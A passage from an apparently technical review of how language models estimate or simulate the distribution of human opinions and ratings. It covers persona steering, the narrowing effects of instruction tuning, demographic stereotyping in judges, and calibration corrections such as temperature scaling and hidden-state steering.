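Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one outcome per call, including step-by-step reasoning and warnings about the bias. The average distance from the target never fell below 0.43. When they asked for the whole distribution in one call, as percentages or as a list of examples, the average distance was 0.03. As with the coin, the prompt already contained the numbers, so the 0.03 shows only that the model can repeat a distribution it has been given.

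Their test on 100 OpinionQA questions did require knowledge of people. They described 100 different people to GPT-4o, asked it to answer as each of them, and pooled the answers. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results. When they instead asked once for the population's percentages, without personas, GPT-4o's estimate was 0.22 away. Giving the personas the demographic details of actual respondents did not help, as the pooled answers were then 0.48 away.

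The pooled answers varied too little partly because the model often repeated its answer when given the same persona and question. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, they were more accurate than the persona answers, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.49.

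Some applications need a separate answer from each simulated person, such as simulations in which those people go on to act. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt, which lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The answers were so concentrated that any added spread would probably have helped, but the differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, which random noise would not achieve. The error was still well above that from asking the model once for percentages.

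Instruction tuning makes the sampling problem worse. Across five target distributions, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.34 in the tuned version, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Further pretraining on text without instructions did not have this effect on Qwen.

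SimBench scores for the two larger OLMo 2 models rose after preference training. This is compatible with Jang and colleagues' results, because SimBench used the percentages the tuned models stated, while Jang and colleagues measured the models' separate answers. The same training could make a model better at estimating the spread of human opinion while making its own answers more one-sided, though differences in model size and task may also contribute to the contrast between the results.

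Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages, then using a random-number generator to draw answers from them. Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 prompting method, extends this idea to open-ended replies. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt asks for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between Verbalized Sampling and their own request for percentages on their survey questions.

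Verbalized Sampling is less clearly useful for producing a wide range of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. This matters little for a judge choosing between A and B, because the judge is already given every possible answer.

### When the percentages contradict the verdict

A model can state that most people would choose A and still choose B when told to answer as one of those people. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens with three open models and the World Values Survey. When the prompt named a country, the answer with the highest token probability differed from the answer with the highest stated percentage on 37% of questions, averaged over the models.

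Stated percentages were closer to human opinion overall than token probabilities, but they were not much better at identifying the most common answer. With partial credit for nearby answers, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.799 with token probabilities and 0.809 with stated percentages, while Llama 3.1 70B did slightly worse with stated percentages. Stated percentages were closer overall mainly because their spread was more like that of human answers, which had an average normalized entropy of 0.766. On average, the stated percentages showed slightly too much disagreement (0.83 to 0.87) and the token probabilities far too little (0.17 to 0.51).

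Liu and colleagues regard the mismatch as a problem for evaluation, because a model could get a good score for percentages that don't describe what it will say when someone uses it. They therefore combine the two readouts:

blend = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

The weight w on the token probabilities is chosen so that the blend usually keeps the model's top answer while staying close to the stated percentages. Suppose that 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. A model states those percentages correctly but gives B a token probability of 0.9. Any w above 0.2 makes B the blend's top answer. At w = 0.3, the blend is 45% for A and 55% for B, which matches the model's top answer but understates human support for A by 15 points.

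Across six models and three survey datasets, the blend raised agreement with the models' own top answers from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the average distance from human opinion, from 0.288 to 0.338. Liu and colleagues call this increase slight, and the blend improved the score on their measure, which subtracts the distance from the rate of agreement and so gives both equal weight. Someone who wants to know how people would answer has no reason to accept a larger distance from human opinion in exchange for more agreement with the model.

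The blend also shows why spread alone is a poor target. Its average normalized entropy was 0.73, almost the same as the human 0.75, while the stated percentages were too flat at 0.85. But the blend was further from the human distributions than the stated percentages were, because it more often put the extra probability on the wrong answer.

A good score for a judge's stated percentages does not validate its votes, so a developer who tests the percentages but uses the votes as labels has not tested the labels.

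### Base models as voters and tuned models as pollsters

SimBench's comparisons of base and tuned models didn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the readout. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave both tasks to both kinds of model. They used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey, three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and prompts for the general public and six groups.

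In the emulation task, a model answered as an interviewee in its own words, and a language-model judge assigned each reply to one of the survey's options. In the estimation task, the model stated percentages. The table gives average total variation distances.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
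| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Tuning made every model much worse at emulation but made the two larger ones better at estimation. The gain was modest, but the readout was the same before and after tuning, so asking for percentages does not fully explain it. The larger base models could also state useful percentages, which suggests that some of the knowledge comes from pretraining.

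Base models' interviews matched human opinion better than tuned models' did, but not especially well. They beat a uniform guess, which had a distance of 0.271, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On earth mover's distance they beat it in 20 of 21, because their errors tended to fall on neighbouring answers. Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them.

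The emulation figures depend on the judge that sorted the interviews, and its agreement with an expert was good but imperfect (a kappa of 0.66). Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same main pattern with token probabilities, which don't require a judge, so the judge's mistakes probably didn't create the result.

They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for percentages. Its answers were 0.142 from the human distribution, about half the distance of the uniform guess. GPT-4's distance in the earlier study was larger, at 0.229, but that study used different questions, and the uniform guess was further off on those too. On the OpinionQA questions alone, GPT-4's error was also about half that of the uniform guess, so the two figures are weak evidence of progress from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

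### Distances below 0.1

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports the lowest distances for a frontier model. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had distances of about 0.06 on opinion surveys, and of 0.037 and 0.033 respectively on questions whose wording did not appear in the training data of the study's own model.

The two Claude models had a much easier task than GPT-4. They received the same input as the study's own model, including the national result for the same question, so they only had to adjust the national percentages for a group, such as an age band or a region. In the experiment by Meister and colleagues, a model had to estimate the group's answers from the question and the group's name, sometimes with the help of answers to other questions.

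| Test | Information about the same question | Baseline | Baseline's distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 | none | uniform guess | 0.363 | 0.229 |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | none | uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| European opinion surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 | national result | national result | about 0.07 | 0.061 |
| European new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 | national result | national result | about 0.06 | 0.033 |

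The European baselines are approximate because they come from larger sets of questions and groups than Claude's answers cover. Even so, copying the national result from the input would have given a distance of about 0.07, which accounts for most of the apparent improvement from 0.229 to 0.061.

On the new questions, Claude's error was roughly 40% lower than the error from copying the national result, which is a harder baseline to beat than a uniform guess. On the opinion surveys, it was about 15% lower.

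Outsiders can't reproduce the comparison exactly because neither the competing model nor its training data is public. The study's author founded the company that sells that model and so has a commercial interest in it beating Claude, which makes Claude's good results on new questions somewhat more credible.

A developer can use the European results directly if a small human sample already gives the overall split and only the differences between groups are missing. When a model judges new chatbot replies, there is usually no human sample to give that split.

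### Recall, rounding and flatness

Models may state survey results correctly because the results were in their training data. Pew and the World Values Survey publish their findings, and many of the questions in these tests are years old. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) acknowledge this risk in their own test in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They compared GPT-4o mini with a large American survey released in March 2023, seven months before the model's training data ended.

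The book ratings offer a partial check on memorization, because Meister and colleagues collected them for their study and no model could have read them beforehand. GPT-4's advantage over human guessers was about 0.13 on OpinionQA with persona steering and only 0.03 on the books. Recall would produce this pattern, but so would general knowledge of American politics, which helps with policy questions and is little help in predicting who wants to read a particular novel. People also failed to beat the uniform guess on the books, so the models' poor results there don't prove that their good results elsewhere came from memory.

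The European study includes 2,145 group results from surveys that took place after the release of its base model. The Claude models came within 0.037 to 0.039 of these results, but the surveys may not have come after Claude's training, and 85% of the results repeat questions from earlier years. A simple rule came within 0.041 by adding each group's last known difference from the national result to the new national result.

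Recall does no harm if the aim is to reproduce a published poll, but it can mislead a developer who takes a good score on polls as evidence of how a model will do on new texts. No poll exists for two replies that a chatbot has just written. On the divided reply pairs that Ni and colleagues used, models' estimates were worse than a fixed guess of 50/50.

Rounding is a smaller problem. The Claude models in the European study answered in whole percentages, which shifts each option by at most half a point. With four options, this adds a distance of at most 0.01, which is trivial next to an error of 0.2 but noticeable next to one of 0.03. Rounding can also erase small differences between groups. The models left the national figure unchanged in 14 to 20% of the cases where a group really differed from the country. When they did change the figure, they moved it in the right direction 87 to 88% of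 the time. Rounding to the nearest five points would be worse, with a distance of up to 0.05 for four options. Asking for a decimal place would reduce the rounding, though the extra digit may not contain any information.

Flat answers could make stated percentages look better than they are, as they did for Mongolia. They cannot account for the whole result, because a completely flat answer would only match the uniform guess, and the better models clearly beat that guess on surveys. The comparison with a uniform guess also matters for the book data, where GPT-4's distance of 0.248 with persona steering is close to its overall average of 0.229 but worse than the distance from giving every option 25%.

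Too much spread can also be harmful. If 95% of people prefer reply A and a model states 80/20, it makes the minority four times its real size. Gong and colleagues found that this error was small compared with the opposite one. Over 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups, the standard deviation of GPT-4o mini's stated distributions was on average 0.042 higher than that of the human answers. When they asked the model to answer 20 times as a member of the group, the standard deviation was 0.423 lower than that of the human answers. The stated distributions were also closer to the human ones in 77% of the comparisons.

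## Steering the judge toward a group or persona

Persona steering tries to represent a group by simulating its members one at a time, rather than asking the model for the whole group's percentages in one reply. The developer gives the model a profile, such as a White woman aged 35 to 39 with a college degree, and asks it to rate the text as that person would. The developer repeats this with many profiles, in proportion to their share of the population, and pools the ratings.

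The arithmetic behind this is sound. If a population consists of several kinds of people, the share who prefer reply A is

P(A) = Σ P(profile) × P(A | profile)

Suppose half of a population has a degree, and 75% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates prefer A. The formula gives the correct overall share, 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.60. A census can provide each profile's proportion of the population, but the model has to estimate the share of each profile that prefers A. Errors in those estimates carry into the pooled result unless they cancel.

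*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) made the strongest early case for the method and introduced the idea of "silicon sampling". Suchecki and Florès (2026) recount in *Answering the persona, not the person* that the simulated people reproduced patterns of attitudes in American surveys, including the American National Election Studies. One test was predicting how people had voted.

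Voting is a favourable case, though, because party identification and ideology strongly predict how an American votes. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, note that earlier work on the election surveys, including that of Argyle and colleagues, put both in the profiles. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by Sen and colleagues in which adding such attitudes to the profile had the strongest and most consistent effect on vote predictions. Age, race and education are much weaker predictors of whether someone will find an email polite.

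### Demographic profiles and text ratings

*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, by Occhipinti and colleagues, tests persona steering on the task judges perform, which is rating texts. People had rated the intimacy of 1,992 tweets, the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and the politeness of 3,718 workplace emails, each on a five-point scale. In total, 971 annotators made 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts, or about six judgments per text. The judges were 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, 11 of them base models and 12 instruction-tuned.

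Each profile stated one or two of the annotator's gender, age, race and education. The researchers read the judge's token probabilities for the five ratings, then compared them with the ratings of the people who matched the profile. The effect of a profile is the change in the alignment score, s:

Δs = s(judge with profile, group) − s(judge without profile, group)

Both terms use the same human ratings, so Δs is positive when the profile moved the judge towards the group and negative when it moved the judge away.

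Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of one of the texts, a Reddit comment. Without a profile, Llama 70B put 40% on the middle rating and 52% on the one above it, and it scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. Telling the model it was a man raised its score against the men to 0.91. Telling it it was a woman raised its score against the women only to 0.67, and it then put 84% on "not offensive at all". Only two of the four women chose that rating, and one chose "very offensive". A profile can therefore improve a judge's score while removing most of the group's disagreement from its ratings.

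A judge given no profile matches some groups better than others. Across all tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated annotators, and nearly all were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between the models' alignment with White annotators and with Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. Every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better than Black ones after the correction for the number of raters. Alignment with men and with women differed by less than 0.01. The education pattern varied by task, and on offensiveness nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

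Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models, and the average effect was positive for every group. The gain was small, at 0.014. Among the instruction-tuned models, five improved, two did not change and five got worse, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average covers large differences between groups. Profiles brought instruction-tuned judges' ratings closer to those of White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education. They moved the ratings further from those of Asian annotators, women, people with a graduate degree and, most of all, Black annotators (−0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to −0.020). A judge told to answer as a Black annotator matched Black annotators' ratings less closely than the same judge with no instruction.

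Most of the harm was on offensiveness ratings, where the effect for Black annotators was −0.074. On a five-point scale, that is equivalent to moving about 30% of the judge's probability one rating further from those annotators' answers. Combining two attributes did not help, and the profile of a Black woman had the worst effect in the study, −0.087 on offensiveness. No minority profile did harm on politeness ratings.

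Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help majority groups and hurt minority groups. This fits their results for race well, but it fits education less well, since profiles helped people with a high-school education and hurt those with graduate degrees. Larger models matched every group better without a profile, but the effect of adding one was unrelated to the number of parameters (r = 0.016).

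### How a profile overshoots

If a group rates comments as slightly more offensive than other people do, giving the judge that group's profile should raise its ratings by the same amount. The next table compares these two differences for instruction-tuned judges. Average ratings run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is one point on the five-point scale.

| Task and group | How far the group is from all annotators | How far the profile moves the judge |
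|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Giving judges the profile of a Black annotator moved their ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the whole pool did, yet their profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, but their profile made the judges rate the emails as more polite. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, because the judges' ratings reflect an expectation about the group instead of the group's actual ratings.

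The overshoot doesn't by itself explain why alignment with Black annotators fell. Suppose a judge without a profile rates comments, on average, b higher than all annotators do. Its average then differs from that of Black annotators by |b − 0.052|, and adding the profile changes the difference to |b + 0.080 − 0.052|, or |b + 0.028|. The profile increases this error only if b is above 0.012. If b is 0, the error falls from 0.052 to 0.028 despite the overshoot. If b is 0.05, it rises from 0.002 to 0.078.

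The damage therefore occurs only when the judge already finds comments more offensive than people do. Consistent with this, the more a profile raised a judge's offensiveness ratings, the more alignment the judge tended to lose (r = −0.93). On politeness, profiles that raised the ratings more tended to improve alignment (r = 0.75), because the judges started far too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Almost any increase made them more accurate, but only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group really differed.

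The same reasoning weakens the favorable result for base models. Without a profile, they overrated offensiveness, and most profiles lowered their ratings. The profile of a Black annotator raised the ratings by only 0.005, a tenth of the real difference. The Asian profile moved base judges' politeness ratings by 0.047 in the wrong direction. Much of the base models' improvement may therefore come from a general correction of their ratings rather than knowledge of the groups. The comparison of 11 matched pairs is still good evidence that instruction tuning changes how a judge responds to a profile.

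A developer can use the wrong profile to check whether a persona prompt improves the judge's match with a group regardless of the profile given. If telling a judge it is White improves its match with Black annotators as much as telling it that it is Black, the gain does not depend on which race the prompt names.

### The wording of the persona

Writing the profile differently might avoid the stereotypes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of writing one, using five instruction-tuned models. The prompts assigned a role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described a third person, or presented the details as interview answers. Some signaled the group through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of a label.

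Interview-style prompts and names led models to write less stereotyped descriptions and to come closer to groups' answers on 100 OpinionQA questions. The models still portrayed some groups as more uniform than others. Self-descriptions by nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas used more words that set their group apart and varied less within the group. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

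Occhipinti and colleagues also tried an interview format, and it made their instruction-tuned judges worse. The effect of a profile fell by 0.020 on average and became negative for all 16 groups. The format barely affected base models' results.

The two studies used different models, tasks and points of comparison. Lutz and colleagues compared persona prompts with one another, so their results show which wording works best, not whether any persona is better than none. An interview format might also help when the question is about someone's opinions but not when the task is to rate someone else's email. Neither result justifies choosing a format without testing it on the texts to be rated. Where a group's real answers are available, using them as examples, as in few-shot steering, is a safer way to reduce stereotyping.

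### Spread between groups and within them

People in a population can disagree because groups differ from one another or because members of the same group differ. In terms of variance, these two parts add up to the whole:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

In the earlier example, 75% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates prefer A. For a choice between two replies, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who prefer A. It is 0.1875 among graduates and 0.2475 among non-graduates, or 0.2175 on average. Each group's share differs from the overall share of 0.60 by 0.15, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is 0.24, and more than 90% of it lies within the groups, so knowing whether someone has a degree helps little in predicting which reply they prefer.

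Now suppose a judge always gives the more common answer of the group in its prompt. Simulated graduates all choose A and simulated non-graduates all choose B. The pooled result is 50/50, only ten points from the real split, and its variance is 0.25, close to the real 0.24. But the difference between the groups has grown from 30 points to 100, and there is no longer any disagreement within each group.

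The pooled result can also miss the disagreement entirely. If 65% of graduates and 55% of non-graduates prefer A, the overall share is still 60%, but both groups now have a majority for A, so every simulated person chooses A. The pooled personas therefore look divided only when the groups' majorities differ, regardless of how divided people are.

Suchecki and Florès measured something close to this with 14,000 European Social Survey participants from 28 countries. They built a simulated respondent from each person's recorded attributes, including country and stated values, and compared the two sets of answers to 15 attitude questions. The table shows how much of the variation in answers could be predicted from the persona, with the total human variance set to 1.

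| | Predictable from the persona | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The study gives the first column directly. The models' totals are calculated from another published figure, the predictable share of each model's own variance (0.695 and 0.731), and are approximate because they combine averages over 15 questions. Gemini's total is close to the human one, so someone checking only the overall spread would have seen little wrong. But the persona accounts for about three times as much variation in Gemini's answers as it does among people, and the variation it doesn't account for is only a third of the human amount.

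Some of the variation in people's answers that a persona can't predict is noise, such as an answer that the same person would change a week later. Suchecki and Florès tested whether noise could explain the gap by assuming lower and lower reliability for the human answers, but the gap remained even at a reliability of 0.5. Running the models again on the same persona did not restore the lost variation either, because differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the human variance that the persona left unexplained.

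The simulated respondents' answers also correlated only weakly with those of the people they were based on (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini). If a persona explains 0.192 of the variance in human answers, the best possible prediction from it would have a correlation of √0.192 = 0.44. The models thus reached about 60% of the achievable correlation. The gap between 0.44 and 1 comes from what the profile leaves out, so no model could close it with the same information.

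### Controversies and consensus in Singapore

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the Singapore part of the World Values Survey. They wrote a profile with 14 demographic details for each of 2,012 respondents, had the model answer as that person 30 times, and compared the results on 27 questions about immigration and ethics.

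The simulated respondents' average answers were moderately accurate, missing the human averages by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the spread of their answers was much less accurate. Their standard deviation was on average 24% of the human one when the model answered a few questions at a time, and 23% when it answered the whole questionnaire at once. On eight questions they all gave the same answer. Every simulated Singaporean, for example, said that claiming benefits one is not entitled to is never justifiable. Real respondents averaged 2.51 on the ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.20.

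Homosexuality was the exception, with the model keeping 70% and 66% of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model recognises it as Singapore's one active moral controversy. This can't be the whole explanation, because people were just as divided over the death penalty (the human standard deviation was 2.99 on both questions), yet the model kept only 21 to 23% of that spread. The profiles included religion and age, which may predict views on homosexuality better than views on the death penalty. If so, the 70% mostly reflects differences between groups, and the model's answers still varied little among profiles with the same age and religion.

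Simulated answers that kept more of the human spread were still inaccurate. On the question about homosexuality, people averaged 3.38, while simulated respondents averaged 5.05 or 4.20, depending on how many questions the model answered at once.

### Repeated answers and missing people

If asking each persona once produces answers that vary too little, a developer might ask the same persona many times. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this in *Probable but Not Valid*, an audit of simulated respondents based on a workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave 31 text-generating models the profiles of 30 employees and asked for each employee's answers 20 times.

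The repeated answers were much too narrow. Their median entropy was 0.32 nats (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.36 for the human population's answers. These values roughly correspond to an even choice among 1.4 options and among 3.9 options, respectively.

In all 31 models, the model's answers pooled across all employees' profiles predicted a given employee better than its repeated answers for that employee's own profile. Pooling helped because it ignored the individual profile. The answer frequencies of other real employees were better predictors still, and the repeated answers had 41 to 104% more error than those frequencies.

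Making each answer less certain is not enough to fix this. The audit also covered 14 "decision models", a recent type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of text. Their probabilities were about as spread out as the human answers, with an entropy of 1.37. Their errors were still 6 to 55% larger than those of the human frequencies, mainly because their average distribution differed from the human one.

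When the audit's researchers changed a profile from manager to non-manager or back, the text-generating models' scores moved by a median of 0.47 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Whether models exaggerate differences between groups therefore depends on the group and the question. But each of these studies of simulated respondents found too little variation among people who share a profile.

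The profiles themselves contained little information useful for predicting answers. A regression on the same 11 details, fitted to other employees' answers, reduced the prediction error by only 1.0% compared with ignoring the profile. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend such simulations only for describing samples, not individuals.

A simulated sample can match the share of people giving each answer on every question and still contain people whose combined answers don't resemble those of real people. Kumagae and Kaneko compared simulated and real Americans with the same demographic attributes, treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a single profile. For every real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people with the worst matches, and divided it by the same figure for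 real people compared with one another, so a second human sample would score 1.

Six models, including GPT-5.4 nano, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. A baseline that drew each answer independently at random from the group's real response shares did better, scoring 1.16 and 1.25. The comparison isn't fair, because the baseline used human data that the models lacked. But even though the baseline's simulated people hold opinions that don't fit together, most real respondents with unusual views had a closer match among them than among the models' personas.

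Three of the models produced simulated people who clustered around typical respondents, which left other respondents without a close match. Adding more simulated people improved the match slowly. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three open-weight models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on a subset of the World Values Survey groups.

This failure matters for a judge when a dataset keeps each annotator's ratings together, for instance so that a developer can find people who consistently prefer short replies. It matters less if the developer only needs the share of people who prefer each reply.

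### Past ratings, stated values and interviews

More detailed profiles should in theory restore the lost spread. As profiles become more detailed, the people who share one become more alike, so more of the population's disagreement is between profiles rather than within them. If every profile described exactly one person, a model could give a single confident answer for each and the pooled answers would still have the right spread. Demographic details are far from specific enough to describe people this precisely.

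The most direct information to give a judge about an annotator is that annotator's own ratings of other texts. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies as finding that a rater's past ratings or values predict new judgments better than demographic labels do. In the first, Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model on past ratings, and in the second, Sorensen and colleagues gave a model a description of each rater's values.

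Values are easier to collect than ratings, because one questionnaire per person can serve for many tasks. But a model may rely on them too heavily. In the European study, stated values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with more than half in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Removing the strongest cue from the prompt didn't solve this, because the next strongest took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Adding values to a profile can therefore make simulated people differ more without making them differ in the ways real people do.

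Interviews provide the most detail for building a persona. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans and tested how well each one reproduced that person's survey answers. Simulations based on interviews did this almost as consistently as the people themselves did when asked again, while those based only on demographics did worse. According to Suchecki and Florès, Peng and colleagues (2026) later ran 19 studies of "digital twins" that drew on rich personal data, and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the twins and the people they represented. The twins also varied less than the people did.

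The measures may explain part of this contrast. A simulation can get many survey answers right by giving the most common answer, but it can only achieve a high correlation by predicting who differs from the average. The type of question also matters. Kim and Lee trained a model on a long-running American survey, and it filled in people's missing answers well but did worse on questions that the survey had never included. A judge of new chatbot replies always faces the second task, predicting opinions on something people have not yet been asked about.

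All of these methods need data from real people, and it is easy to underestimate how much. A developer who wants 100 simulated annotators and gives the model 20 past ratings from each needs 2,000 human ratings of similar texts. (The annotators in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* gave about 45 each.) With the same number of ratings, the developer could have 20 people rate each of 100 new texts and directly estimate how divided people are about each one.

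Simulated annotators save money only if there are many more texts than that. Collecting 20 human ratings for each of 50,000 texts would take a million ratings, so needing only 2,000 would save a lot of money if the simulation worked. The developer can test this by holding back some of each person's ratings and checking whether the simulated annotators reproduce the split on those texts. The 100 people must also come from the intended population.

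## Correcting the judge with human ratings

A developer who has human ratings of some texts can turn them into simulated annotators, or can use them to measure how the judge's answers differ from people's and correct its answers on new texts. Some corrections change only the probabilities the judge returns, and others change its calculation partway through. Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

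Any of these corrections can bring a judge's ratings closer to people's on average. A correction may capture which texts divide people, or only that people's ratings vary more than the judge's. In the second case, it makes the judge less certain about every text, including those on which people agree.

### One temperature for every text

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, is the flattening that Meister and colleagues applied to models' token probabilities. It divides the judge's raw score for each answer, called a logit, by one number T:

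qᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i, and a T above 1 flattens the distribution. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on human-labelled texts. The loss is usually −ln q(majority label), averaged over the texts.

Majority labels are a poor target for correcting a judge, just as they are for expected calibration error. If a judge picks the majority answer on 90% of texts, fitting it to these labels pushes its confidence towards about 90%, however narrow the majorities are. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the effect on ChaosNLI with small text classifiers. The temperature that best matched the human distributions was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to majority labels, and using it lowered the Brier score by 0.045 to 0.134. For photographs of everyday objects, on which people disagree much less, the reduction was at most 0.003.

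Even when T is fitted to human distributions, no single value can match human opinion on two pairs of replies if the judge gives both pairs the same probabilities but people don't. Suppose a judge assigns 97% to reply A in both pairs, while 60% of people prefer A in the first pair and 97% do in the second. The difference between the judge's two logits is ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.48 for both pairs. A temperature of 8.6 lowers the judge's probability to 60% for the first pair, but also for the second. A temperature of 1 is right for the second pair but leaves the first at 97%.

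A temperature of about 2.7 minimizes the average Brier score and gives 78.5% for both pairs. It lowers the score from 0.137 to 0.068 but leaves the average total variation distance unchanged. Before, the judge was wrong by 37 points on one pair and right on the other, and now it is wrong by 18.5 points on each.

Temperature scaling works only slightly better if the judge is already less certain about the divided pair. If the judge starts at 90% on that pair and 99% on the other, the temperature that brings the first to 60% brings the second to 70%. With two possible answers, a temperature also never changes which pairs the judge is surer about, so it cannot improve a pairwise judge's ranking of pairs from most to least divisive.

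### Moving probability between answers

A temperature cannot help a judge that gives a summary 3 out of 5 when nearly everyone gives it 5, because it only flattens or sharpens the distribution around the judge's own favourite. Dirichlet calibration can move probability from one answer to another:

q′ ∝ exp(W ln q + b)

W is a table of weights that lets the judge's probability for each answer affect the corrected probability of every other answer, and b raises or lowers each answer's corrected probability whatever probabilities the judge gives. A five-point scale needs 30 numbers, 25 in W and 5 in b. The loss is −ln q′(y), averaged over the individual ratings y, so when people split 60/40, the loss is lowest when the corrected probabilities are also 60/40.

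Steindl and colleagues proposed NAPHA in 2026 to treat certain and uncertain verdicts differently. It sorts texts into three equal groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution and trains a small neural network for each group, using the KL divergence from the human shares as the loss. This works if the judge's uncertainty is a guide to human disagreement, but Cong and colleagues found it a very poor guide in their study of news summaries.

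*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for output corrections, after testing three of them on four models with 2,000 texts labelled for emotion. Isotonic regression, which fits a separate rising curve for each emotion from the model's rate to the human rate, reduced the distance most. It also made the models' entropy follow human entropy more closely from text to text, which uniform flattening would not be expected to do. The best corrected model still performed much worse than a model fine-tuned on the human labels.

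All these methods use only the judge's probabilities, so two texts with the same probabilities receive the same correction, however differently people react to them. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) partly addresses this limitation for judges available only through an API. It fits a statistical model that predicts human ratings from the judge's ratings and can also include features of the texts that might explain why the judge's ratings differ from people's. The correction improved predictions even without these features.

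### Changing the hidden state

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer before it answers. Two texts that get the same verdict can have different hidden states, for example because only one contains sarcasm. People may disagree about the sarcasm even if the judge's verdict doesn't reflect it.

Human-Residual Steering, the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, adds a correction to the hidden state h at a single layer and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation:

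h′ = h + αVa(x)

V contains a few directions (eight in most experiments) in which the hidden state can move. A small linear function computes a(x), the distance to move in each direction, from the hidden state and the judge's original logits for text x. α sets the overall strength. The judge's weights don't change, and the method needs no human ratings of the new text.

For ordered ratings, the training loss is the ranked probability score:

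RPS(P, y) = Σ (F(k) − [y ≤ k])², for k = 1 to n − 1

F(k) is the predicted share of ratings at or below k, and [y ≤ k] is 1 if the rater's answer y is at or below k and 0 otherwise. The loss averages this score over a text's raters and adds a small penalty for large corrections. If 60% of raters choose A over B, predicting 60% gives an average score of 0.24, and predicting 97% gives 0.38. For unordered answers, the loss is the log loss used in Dirichlet calibration, applied to slightly smoothed human shares.

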